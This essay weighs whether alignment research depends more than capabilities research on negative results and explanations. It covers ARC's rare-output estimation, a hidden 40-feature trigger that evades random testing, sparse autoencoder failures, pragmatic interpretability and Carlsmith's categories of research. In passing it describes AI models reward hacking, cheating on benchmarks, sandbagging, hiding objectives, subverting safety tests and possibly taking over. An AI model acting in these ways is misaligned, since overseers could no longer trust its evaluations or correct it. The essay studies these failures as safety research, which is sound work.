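Christiano is more willing to generalise from simple cases. If a technique fails on simple kinds of thinking, he doubts that it will succeed on complicated ones, because he has not seen any alignment proposal that needs complexity to work. But Anthropic pointed out that some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, can only work on large models. A debate between weak models might fail because they argue badly, which would be weak evidence of how the method performs with better debaters.

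### From failures to a working method

Researchers who have a list of failures may still not know what to do instead. Sometimes the list suggests a repair, as it did for Yan and Hewitt. Christiano hopes that if he keeps failing, he can combine the stories of failure into an argument that the problem is impossible, or at least identify the case that makes it hard. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, the list might be enough, because it has to support a decision not to build the system.

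A developer who does want to build the system needs to know whether its own model is in the conditions where the method fails. This can be as difficult as identifying those conditions in the first place. Yan and Hewitt found that monitoring is unreliable when the reward differs from what the developer intended. They studied this problem because developers cannot fully verify the rewards in complicated training environments, and a developer who knew that a reward was flawed would probably have fixed it.

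The same study bears on whether alignment researchers need failure results more than capabilities researchers do. The reward went up and the reasoning usually looked obedient, so both signals a developer would normally watch were reassuring. Yan and Hewitt could see the failure only because they had also written the true reward. By contrast, running the proposed experiments was enough to show when Lin and colleagues' predictor was wrong.

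The contrast is weaker for flaws that make a product worse. Users would soon complain about answers three times too long or programs that fail their tests, and a company has commercial reasons to listen. A judge's bias toward one developer's responses could go unnoticed for much longer. Alignment researchers have the greater need to look for failures when a flaw leaves the system just as useful to the people paying for it.

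## The argument that alignment needs explanations, not only methods that work

A list of known failures helps with conditions that somebody has already tried. For other conditions, a developer has to reason from how the system works. Nobody can do this for a network that works for unknown reasons. Paul Christiano makes this complaint in *Returning to ARC*, which he wrote in August 2026 when he came back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He adds that people cannot look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and tell that something has gone wrong.

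Christiano's main worry is that good behaviour in training can have more than one cause. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it cheats. The model might learn to avoid cheating, or it might learn to avoid being penalised. Either kind of model would score equally well in training, but the two would behave differently when they could cheat without being penalised. Explaining how a model produces its behaviour might show which kind it is, because the two kinds reach the same behaviour by different computations.

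Most current alignment work tries to influence how training generalises, to stop models from doing harm, or to detect misalignment. Christiano thinks all three approaches could fail together. If very capable models always learn to seek reward, adjusting the details of training will not help. Monitoring will fail once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Detecting misalignment does not show developers how to fix it. He sees a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, existing methods will no longer let developers get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He does not consider the other 70–80% safe, since developers might apply workable methods badly. One reader thought even this too optimistic, arguing that most of what developers call alignment technique is ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards.

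### ARC's plan and its two bets

ARC wants to explain why a powerful network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and turn those predictions into a better loss function (the quantity that training reduces). Other researchers who study generalisation mostly keep the loss function and change something else, such as the network's architecture or the order of its training data. ARC hopes to train directly against a model's predicted behaviour in situations that researchers can't create in a laboratory.

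The plan depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano imagines simulating billiard balls and finding, to his surprise, that they gather on one side of the table. In mathematics and physics, people have eventually explained almost every surprise of this sort well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. He thinks neural networks are just more complex than such systems, and that this bet is very likely to succeed.

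ARC's riskier assumption is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Developers now find much more complicated behaviours by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights automatically, and ARC hopes to find the explanations the same way. Christiano gives this less than an even chance of working.

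He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant. Counting some smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC fails, he thinks it may well find out within 6 to 12 months. These are guesses by ARC's own director, but they are modest, and he presents the plan as a backup in case other methods fail.

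People would not be able to read the explanations ARC wants. Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program should predict how often it wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the explanation would predict a lower chance of winning, without describing the program as no longer trying. Similarly, ARC might ask how likely it is that people investigating an incident would find something horribly wrong.

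The question about the incident partly addresses a reader's objection that nobody could discover alignment by analysing a network's computation alone, because alignment depends on what people want and on the circumstances. The question leaves those judgements to the investigators. Christiano admits that it would not cover a takeover hidden so well that the investigators noticed nothing, and that handling this case would take more philosophical work.

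### What a mechanism can add to testing

A very simple network shows why someone might prefer a mechanism to a large number of tests. Suppose each input has 40 yes-or-no features, all independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Write each feature as x = +1 or −1. One neuron computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ − 39),

where each weight w is also +1 or −1. If every feature has the same sign as its weight, the sum of the products is 40 and the neuron outputs 1. If even one feature has the wrong sign, the sum is at most 38 and the neuron outputs 0. The network misbehaves only when this neuron is active, which happens for one input in 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion.

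Ten million random tests have about a 1 in 110,000 chance (10^7 / 2^40) of revealing the misbehaviour, and a 95% chance would take about 3.3 trillion tests. Someone who understands the neuron can instead read the trigger from the signs of its 40 weights and calculate how rare it is without running the network.

The rarity is not very reassuring, because it depends on the inputs being random. An attacker who learned the trigger could use it every time. And if the 40 features together indicated that nobody was supervising the model, the misbehaviour might never appear in testing but appear constantly in use.

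Real networks are much harder to read, since they spread each computation over many neurons and use each neuron in many computations. A network could also have a behavior that is triggered only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled summary that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, matches a stored value. Someone who understood this mechanism would know that a trigger existed and roughly how rare it was, but might be unable to find it.

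### ARC's attempts to estimate rare outputs

ARC has tried to estimate rare behaviour in real networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as fragments of Python code, and asked how often each model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew these probabilities only from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They limited the methods under test to 65,536 runs, and with that many runs ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

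One approach, importance sampling, favours inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for this by giving them less weight. An input drawn a thousand times too often gets a thousandth of the weight. The other approach, activation extrapolation, can work without any examples of the rare output. In one version, the researchers record the model's activations on ordinary inputs and split each into two parts. They treat the parts as independent and combine every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations would yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.

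Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually gave the better estimates. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, the same search developers already do to find failures to train against. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in activation extrapolation for cases where that search fails.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both importance sampling and activation extrapolation. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, because the two parts it treats as independent may only be uncorrelated. They also criticised Wu and Hilton's comparison of the methods. It could not handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton had first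 adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion is about as likely as 30 heads in a row, and a single coin toss is easy to study. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat activation extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Which method is better therefore depends on whether a developer worries more about missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

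ARC has since turned to simpler networks. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC's goal is now to outperform random sampling at understanding what networks output. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, that a method using a network's structure should be able to match or beat random sampling on anything sampling can estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reaches the goal for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. The method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network. If the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high, it is faster than sampling by a factor of about n, the number of neurons in a layer. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic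 estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on networks with 256 neurons per layer. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30% with about as much computation as N random tests.

This is progress, but it would not be enough for the 40-feature trigger. A hundredfold gain would let the computation needed for ten million tests reach probabilities of about one in a billion, and the trigger is another 1,100 times rarer. The method also assumes random weights. Training gives a network structure that the method does not track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects trained networks to be much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a trained network with only 432 parameters, for which even matching random sampling would be a major research breakthrough.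 In August 2026, Christiano still considered explaining the AlgZoo networks a huge milestone. Frontier models have trillions of parameters, so there is good reason to doubt that explaining them will be feasible.

### How a convincing story can pass for an explanation

ARC compares its estimates with the results of sampling, so it knows that it has not succeeded. Most of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has had no comparable test. Zach Furman, who has written about the field's methods, argues that carelessness does little harm in capabilities research because benchmarks quickly eliminate bad ideas. Interpretability has no benchmark for whether researchers now understand a network's internals, so those who are equally careless can keep a bad idea for years.

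Furman's examples are techniques that became popular and then stalled when later work showed that their insights were mostly noise, easy to fake or true only in selected cases. He also recalls an experiment that applied standard neuroscience tools to the 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The tools produced plausible accounts of the chip that entirely missed how it works.

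One remedy is to practise on networks whose mechanisms researchers already know. Furman supports this but warns that researchers cannot be sure which mechanism a normally trained network has learned, and that a network forced to learn a particular mechanism may not resemble a normal one.

Researchers can also check an explanation by intervening on the network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a single direction in a model's activations causes it to refuse harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply. Other explanations predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people, or which unusual input will fool it.

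These checks can mislead because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which can make an important part look irrelevant. A successful intervention may also fit more than one explanation. Removing the direction might work because it represented either the decision to refuse or the recognition that the request was harmful. To tell which, a researcher could check whether the altered model still describes the request as harmful.

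### The failure results on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have put an enormous amount of work into sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. They hoped that each latent would correspond to a concept the model uses, and they worked hard to improve how accurately a few latents could reconstruct the original activations. But an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the latents are the model's concepts, and nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare them with.

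In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, in which they used the activations of a 9-billion-parameter model to detect prompts asking for help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) absent from the training prompts. A score of 1 meant the detector ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 was no better than chance.

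The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It scored 1.0 on prompts similar to its training data and 0.999 on the new ones. A detector with a single latent could not fit the training prompts. A detector with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected a detector built from a few meaningful concepts to ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

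To give the autoencoders a fair chance, the team trained them further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. The team then applied a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse than one on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, so the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

The autoencoders also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to realise that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Fixing this improved the linear probe's data too, so the comparison probably understates what the autoencoders contributed.

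Other tests of sparse autoencoders were also disappointing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders where they had seemed to have an advantage, including at spotting flaws in data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly fooled by promising results until they tried hard to find a strong baseline and the improvement disappeared. This is the sort of self-deception Furman warns about. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

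The results are weaker evidence about explanation in general. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case knowing every concept would not produce a better detector. Alternatively, the relevant concepts may exist but the autoencoders may learn them badly. Their experiment could not distinguish these possibilities.

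### The case for partial understanding

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its new "pragmatic" approach is to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team does not think work on full reverse-engineering should stop, but it argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

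The team's strongest evidence is its own experience. It spent the first half of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. It learned much more once it asked what people could do with them. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting new hypotheses, but lose to simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Complete understanding of models also seems to be getting harder to reach, since models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools. Partial understanding has helped with real safety problems. For example, Anthropic reduced a model's awareness of being tested by shifting its activations along a direction derived from one pair of prompts.

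The team also wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the chance that transformative AI arrives much sooner. A complete explanation that takes thirty years will not help with systems that developers deploy in five years.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already questioned the main reason for wanting complete explanations. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argued that current approaches will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. Researchers can find evidence that a network contains a mechanism for deception, but proving that it contains none seems extremely hard, because they might have missed it. People who distrust behavioural tests because they can miss deception have often assumed that interpretability would do better. Nanda thinks they hold behavioural tests to a standard they don't apply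 to interpretability, which he sees as one useful layer among several imperfect defences.

He would still value an incomplete view of a model's thoughts. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, suggests that a tool would help if it detected 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. How much it helps depends on which concepts it misses. If it misses them at random, it will probably catch a model that thinks about deception on several occasions. But suppose the tool can never detect 10% of concepts, and detects each of the others 90% of the time. The chance of detecting a given concept is then 81% after one check, 89% after two, and never more than 90% however many checks people run. That limit would be lower if training favoured deception that the tool could not detect.

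### Replies to the pragmatists

Richard Ngo replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its way of choosing projects steers people away from deep scientific discoveries. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could reduce risk substantially even if nobody fully solves alignment.

The pragmatic approach can also fail if researchers choose the wrong tasks. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts about lying, which would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss strategic deception. The team recommends regularly looking for ways in which doing well on a task might not achieve the real goal, but this is hard to detect if nobody can observe the real goal. Judging every project against simple baselines could also eliminate work that improves understanding but does not yet improve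 a score, and mathematicians might have abandoned some good theories if they had applied a similar test.

Yet ARC's experience supports the pragmatists on one point, that a demanding test can help even researchers who want complete explanations. ARC had introduced the general method behind its 2026 result four years earlier, but says it discovered the details that made the method accurate only because it had begun trying to beat random sampling. Unlike a typical safety benchmark, this test directly measures how well researchers can predict a network from its structure.

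Christopher Potts of Stanford University takes a position between Nanda's and Christiano's. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that large networks are not too complicated to explain, because they are closed, deterministic systems that humans built. Biologists study systems without these advantages and are not discouraged. He compares engineers who see no need for theories of AI to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. He also argues that interpretability has improved AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another family of language models.

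Potts finds it hardest to answer the objection that interpretability has not made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to identify a mechanism. Anthropic's work on test awareness, which Google DeepMind described four months after Potts wrote, is closer to the kind of success he had no example of.

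If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, Potts would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he thinks behavioural tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise. This division of effort is sensible if the explanations are ready by then, but Christiano's 10% figure suggests they may not be.

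### How complete an explanation has to be

A partial explanation can reveal a problem, but ruling one out requires an explanation that covers everywhere it could be. In the 40-feature example, someone could discover the trigger by understanding one neuron and ignoring the rest of the network. To show that the network has no other trigger, they would have to account for every neuron that might contain one.

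The usual measures of how much an explanation covers do not help much here, because an explanation might correctly predict a network's behaviour on 99.9999% of inputs and still omit a trigger that occurs once in a trillion. This is the best reason for ARC's insistence on exhaustive understanding. ARC's formal standard measures how much of a network's behaviour would still surprise someone who had the explanation. Roughly, the explanation is complete when it accounts for everything that training put into the network. Meeting this standard would answer Nanda's question about how researchers would know that they had not missed something, but nobody has met it for a model of practical interest.

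Partial explanation can still make a null finding more trustworthy. In the example of ten reassuring studies that might share a false assumption, the probability of scheming stayed at about 2.2% however many similar studies researchers added. Suppose they also examine the model's internals with a tool that misses half of all scheming models and wrongly flags one safe model in ten. If the tool does not depend on the same assumption and finds nothing, the odds against scheming grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability falls to about 1.2%. This result would lower the probability more than any number of similar studies, but it would not come close to ruling scheming out.

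Capabilities researchers benefit from explanations too, as induction heads show. But they can train a model with a new design and measure whether it is better, even if the explanation that inspired the design was wrong. Alignment researchers can often test a fix for a visible fault, such as sycophancy, in the same way. They depend more on explanation when they need to predict behaviour that they cannot safely provoke or that is too rare to sample. A wrong explanation could then go unnoticed until the model was in use.

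## The argument that both fields rest on the same standards of evidence

Carlsmith thinks researchers can settle questions with a score in only part of capabilities research, although the arguments so far mostly treat the whole field this way. In April 2025, he sorted research into three kinds according to how people judge it. He put much of alignment research in the same group as physics, biology and some capabilities research. If he is right, researchers in both fields often need negative results and explanations for the same reasons, and only part of alignment research is unusual.

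### Three ways of judging research

People judge some work by whether a number improved. Carlsmith calls this "number go up", and his standard example is how well a model predicts text from the internet. Capabilities researchers have many such numbers, and alignment researchers have some too, such as how often a model hacks its reward or flatters its user.

Carlsmith calls his second group normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier than whether a loss went down, but scientists have a good record of agreeing on the answers. Carlsmith credits this to scientists continually testing their ideas against new data and to people being fairly good at checking mathematics. Fields tend to struggle where these checks are scarce. For example, neuroscientists have limited experimental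 access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

The remaining group is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future. A prediction about 2040 may have a definite right answer, but nobody can look up that answer when deciding whether to rely on the prediction. The grouping depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

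Conceptual alignment research includes theories of what an agent is, overall strategies, and early proposals such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Such work can become testable as models improve. Researchers can now test debate by assigning one model to argue for a true answer and another to argue for a false one, then seeing which answer a judge with no prior knowledge accepts.

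### Better access than biologists have

Carlsmith's examples of alignment research as normal science include a study by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can investigate this result as a biologist would, by repeating the experiment with different models, changing one feature of the training data at a time, and testing each proposed explanation on a new case.

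Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed to do this. They can observe and alter a network's internals as well as its behaviour, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Yan and Hewitt, for instance, trained two copies of the same model on the same prompts with different rewards, whereas a biologist comparing two treatments cannot start with two copies of the same patient. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. That difference could disappear if the usual first stage of training produces scheming models, because researchers might then have to run many versions of that stage.

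Critics of experimental alignment work usually point out that even excellent access to today's models does not by itself show what future models will do. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over, but replies that people often predict things they have never observed. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. Anyone who thinks the evidence will stop applying needs to explain why the opportunity to take over would change the behaviour.

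The comparison with Bob is weaker than it looks. Confidence in Bob depends not only on observations of him but also on people's long experience of handing each other knives. There is no similar record of how AI systems behave when they have a real chance to take over. Critics also offer the explanation that a system might behave well because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems might subvert the tests meant to assess them, and calls this a crucial issue.

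Carlsmith is more persuasive when he responds to the claim that safety requires deeper understanding than experiments can provide. Its proponents sometimes compare a superintelligence to a rocket, since engineers have to understand rockets extremely well. Carlsmith replies by asking how much of what engineers learned about rockets and nuclear reactors came from ideas they could not test by experiment or check with mathematics. A demand for explanation is therefore compatible with normal science, and physics has many tested explanations.

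### Higher stakes, and work that nobody can test

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers also have trouble judging AI-written work. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities research needs. Someone who asks an AI system for a plan to build more advanced AI might get one that flatters their own mistaken ideas. Companies will want to fix these problems for commercial reasons, and some of the fixes should also help alignment researchers.

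But the consequences of a mistake may differ. If a capabilities researcher trusts bad work, a training run fails and the team tries again. If a developer trusts bad work in an argument that a model is safe, the developer may not get a second attempt, or the first mistake may already have done serious harm. This is Carlsmith's stakes argument, and it doesn't depend on alignment research being harder to judge than capabilities research.

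The commercial fixes might also come too late. Companies could automate capabilities research long before they automate biology, which would leave little time to apply lessons from other sciences to alignment. They might also get AI systems to do fuzzy work by training them on crisp tasks until they are generally capable enough, and systems that capable might be more likely to scheme. If they did scheme, the record of normal science would be less reassuring, because reviewers in physics and biology have mostly had to catch honest mistakes and careless work, and have seldom faced many colleagues trying to mislead them.

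Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, where people have a much weaker record. Philosophers often agree about which papers are good but still disagree about the answers. Alignment researchers don't even agree about which existing alignment research is good. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* mentions greater dependence on conceptual breakthroughs as one reason safety research might be harder to automate than capabilities research.

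Carlsmith is closer to Bowkis and colleagues than his optimism suggests. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But someone would still have to decide whether those systems were safe to use. He accepts that combining many kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk is at least partly conceptual work, and this is the step Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong.

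### An objection from biology

One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it understated how much conceptual work normal science contains. The reader had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably reproduce both numbers. The reader thought the shorter time measured how quickly the chemical drifted out of the gap between the cells, and that people had wrongly assumed it left by being reabsorbed.

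Carlsmith replied that noticing such an error takes conceptual thought, but that scientists can probably test the explanation once someone proposes it. The reader objected that when an AI system points out a flaw in an analysis, people have something to check, but when it reports that nothing is missing, they have no easy way to confirm this. Carlsmith answered that he was looking for ways in which alignment would be harder than capabilities research, and that capabilities researchers also have to get good suggestions out of AI systems and would like to know what those systems have missed.

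Both seem to be right. "Nothing is missing" is a null finding, which is hard to trust in biology and in capabilities research as well. Another reader thought Carlsmith should have dropped his three groups and discussed only how easy progress is to verify. That reader suspected that a few scientists often work out the truth from indirect evidence, then collect more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers have no equivalent way to end an argument, so their bad ideas can survive indefinitely.

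### What machine learning researchers say about their own field

If capabilities research is partly normal science, people can judge it by the same standards, and some machine learning researchers think it does badly by them. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that papers often presented speculation as explanation and failed to identify what had caused their improvements. A paper might credit a new design for gains that came from more careful tuning of the model's settings.

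One of their examples is batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly a change in each layer's inputs during training. Other papers repeated this as fact, although the original paper never made clear how to measure the shift. Later work suggested the explanation was wrong, but people kept using batch normalisation because it worked.

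Ali Rahimi, then at Google, had made a similar complaint in December 2017 while accepting an award at the field's largest conference. He compared machine learning to alchemy, which produced useful things from false theories. He thought alchemy was acceptable for a photo-sharing service but wanted sounder knowledge behind systems that affect health care and public debate. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers often build things before anyone can explain them, as they did when they built the steam engine before thermodynamics was developed.

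LeCun's history is correct, but it also supports Rahimi's argument. Early steam boilers exploded fairly often, and engineers could learn from the explosions because each one did limited damage. Practice can come before theory when people survive the failures. Rahimi's examples of a photo-sharing service and a health-care system suggest that he too thought the need for explanation depended on what a system was for, and both could use the same machine learning.

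Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the machine learning community should publish more negative results. They describe the field's usual null hypothesis as the claim that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A negative result is then any study that cannot reject this claim. It may concern a new method that fails to beat existing ones, or an established method that does worse than expected.

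Reports that an established method fails are easier to publish, and some have been influential. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues found that recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were hard to train because the training signal tends to vanish as it passes back through many steps. When a new method doesn't outperform existing ones, the result is more likely to go unreported, and other teams may then spend time and computing power on the same idea. Karl and colleagues compare the machine learning community to a reinforcement learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback.

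Leaving out negative results can also mislead readers. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods, of which 10 are real improvements. Their experiments detect a real improvement 80% of the time and give a false positive for a useless method 5% of the time. They will find about 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones (5% of 90). If they publish only these successes, about 36% of their published findings will be wrong (4.5 / 12.5), and outsiders won't know about the other 87 or so attempts.

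Karl and colleagues also question whether the scores measure anything that people need. They cite a review by Roberts and colleagues of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and found that none of the models was of any clinical use. In several machine learning competitions, the winner's lead was smaller than the random variation in the evaluation. By contrast, Karl and colleagues think medicine has a clear measure of success, which is whether a drug makes more patients well more quickly.

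So capabilities researchers need negative results and explanations, and do not always have them. But the field has advanced very quickly while neglecting both, which supports the view that it depends on them less. The COVID-19 models are an exception that helps to explain why the field usually needs them less. The models had good scores, but a mistake could harm a patient, and doctors needed to know whether the scores would hold up in a different hospital.

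### What a coding score measures

Capability scores can fail even on tasks that seem ideal for scoring. SWE-bench tests programming with real bugs that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and whether everything else still works.

OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct repairs. Some checked for details that the report never mentioned, while others could fail for reasons such as the version of Python on the computer. In 2024, OpenAI asked experienced programmers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three people judging each one independently. It kept 500 and called the new set SWE-bench Verified.

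Two years later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described what the reviewers had missed. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that would reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

Flawed tests make a model look worse than it is, while remembered answers make it look better. If the tests for the 82 flawed problems rejected every correct repair except the expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the expected repairs could score as low as 84% (418 / 500). A model that scored 90% might then have done so partly by remembering answers. The audit deliberately chose problems that a model found hard, so it does not show that most of the benchmark was faulty. But developers would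 still have to know which fault was responsible to interpret a difference of a few points.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. For a model that solves 80% of 500 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A one-point lead on a single run is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even if every test is sound.

Cheating can affect a result much more than chance does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it gave the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether it counted successful attempts that involved cheating as failures, left them out or counted them as successes. Each method measures something slightly different. The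 highest figure is more than 24 times the lowest.

Anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of ability assumes that the model had not seen the answers and did not cheat. Both are claims that something is absent, and people can wrongly accept them if a poor search misses leaked answers or cheating. Capabilities research therefore relies on null findings even when its published result is a single positive number.

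### Claims that a capability is absent

Sometimes the main question is whether a model lacks a capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that one of its models had reached the critical level of cyber capability, the highest level in its scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. As with sabotage, one successful attack can show that the model has the capability, but failed attempts are harder to interpret because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

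A company that checks whether its model is too dangerous to release is doing safety work, even though its claim is about capabilities. The example therefore doesn't establish that capabilities research depends on showing absence in the same way as alignment research. It is better evidence that the difficulty of showing absence comes from the claim itself, since the testers face it although their question isn't about the model's intentions.

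An absence of ability is also somewhat easier to test for than an absence of bad intentions. Testers who suspect they have underestimated a model can train it on the task, give it better tools or let it try a thousand times. If it still fails, they can reasonably be more confident that it lacks the ability. This works less well if the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, because the testers then need to know something about its motives to measure its ability.

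### Dividing the claims instead of the fields

These examples suggest sorting research by the kind of claim it makes. The table gives a capabilities example and an alignment example for each of four common kinds of claim.

| Claim | In capabilities research | In alignment research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure improved | Validation loss fell | Covert actions fell | A repeat with a different result |
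| An event occurred | A model solved a new problem | A model sabotaged its task | Evidence that people misread the record |
| A cause explains a result | A new design produced the gain | A flawed reward produced the hacking | A new case that contradicts the prediction |
| Something is absent | No test answers in the training data | No hidden objective | One confirmed example |

Researchers in the two fields have similar work to do in the first three rows. Others can repeat a measurement of covert actions, just as they can repeat a measurement of loss. The further claim that a model has stopped scheming belongs in the last row.

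Both problems in the last row are hard, but the alignment one is harder. A developer that wants to know whether test answers leaked into its training data can search the data for copies of them, and it can write new problems and see whether the model's score drops. Nobody has a list of possible hidden objectives to search for, and a model that has one might help conceal it.

The fields also differ in how often a decision depends on showing that something is absent. A capabilities researcher who cannot establish that a benchmark is free of leaked answers can switch to another benchmark or try the model on some real work. A developer deciding whether to release a powerful model has to judge whether dangerous behaviour is absent, and no improvement in a measure can replace that judgement, which much alignment research exists to support. This difference gives some support to the claim that alignment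 research depends more on negative results and explanation, but it is narrower than a difference between two kinds of science.

### Whether revenue settles the matter

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the fields do differ. In the commenter's view, however flawed the benchmarks are, people can eventually judge capabilities research by fairly objective results, such as revenue from AI or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity, while they can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be wrong. The commenter added that capabilities researchers can always recover from a failure and try again. Carlsmith basically agreed, and thought it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar point about profit, but notes that this feedback may be sparse.

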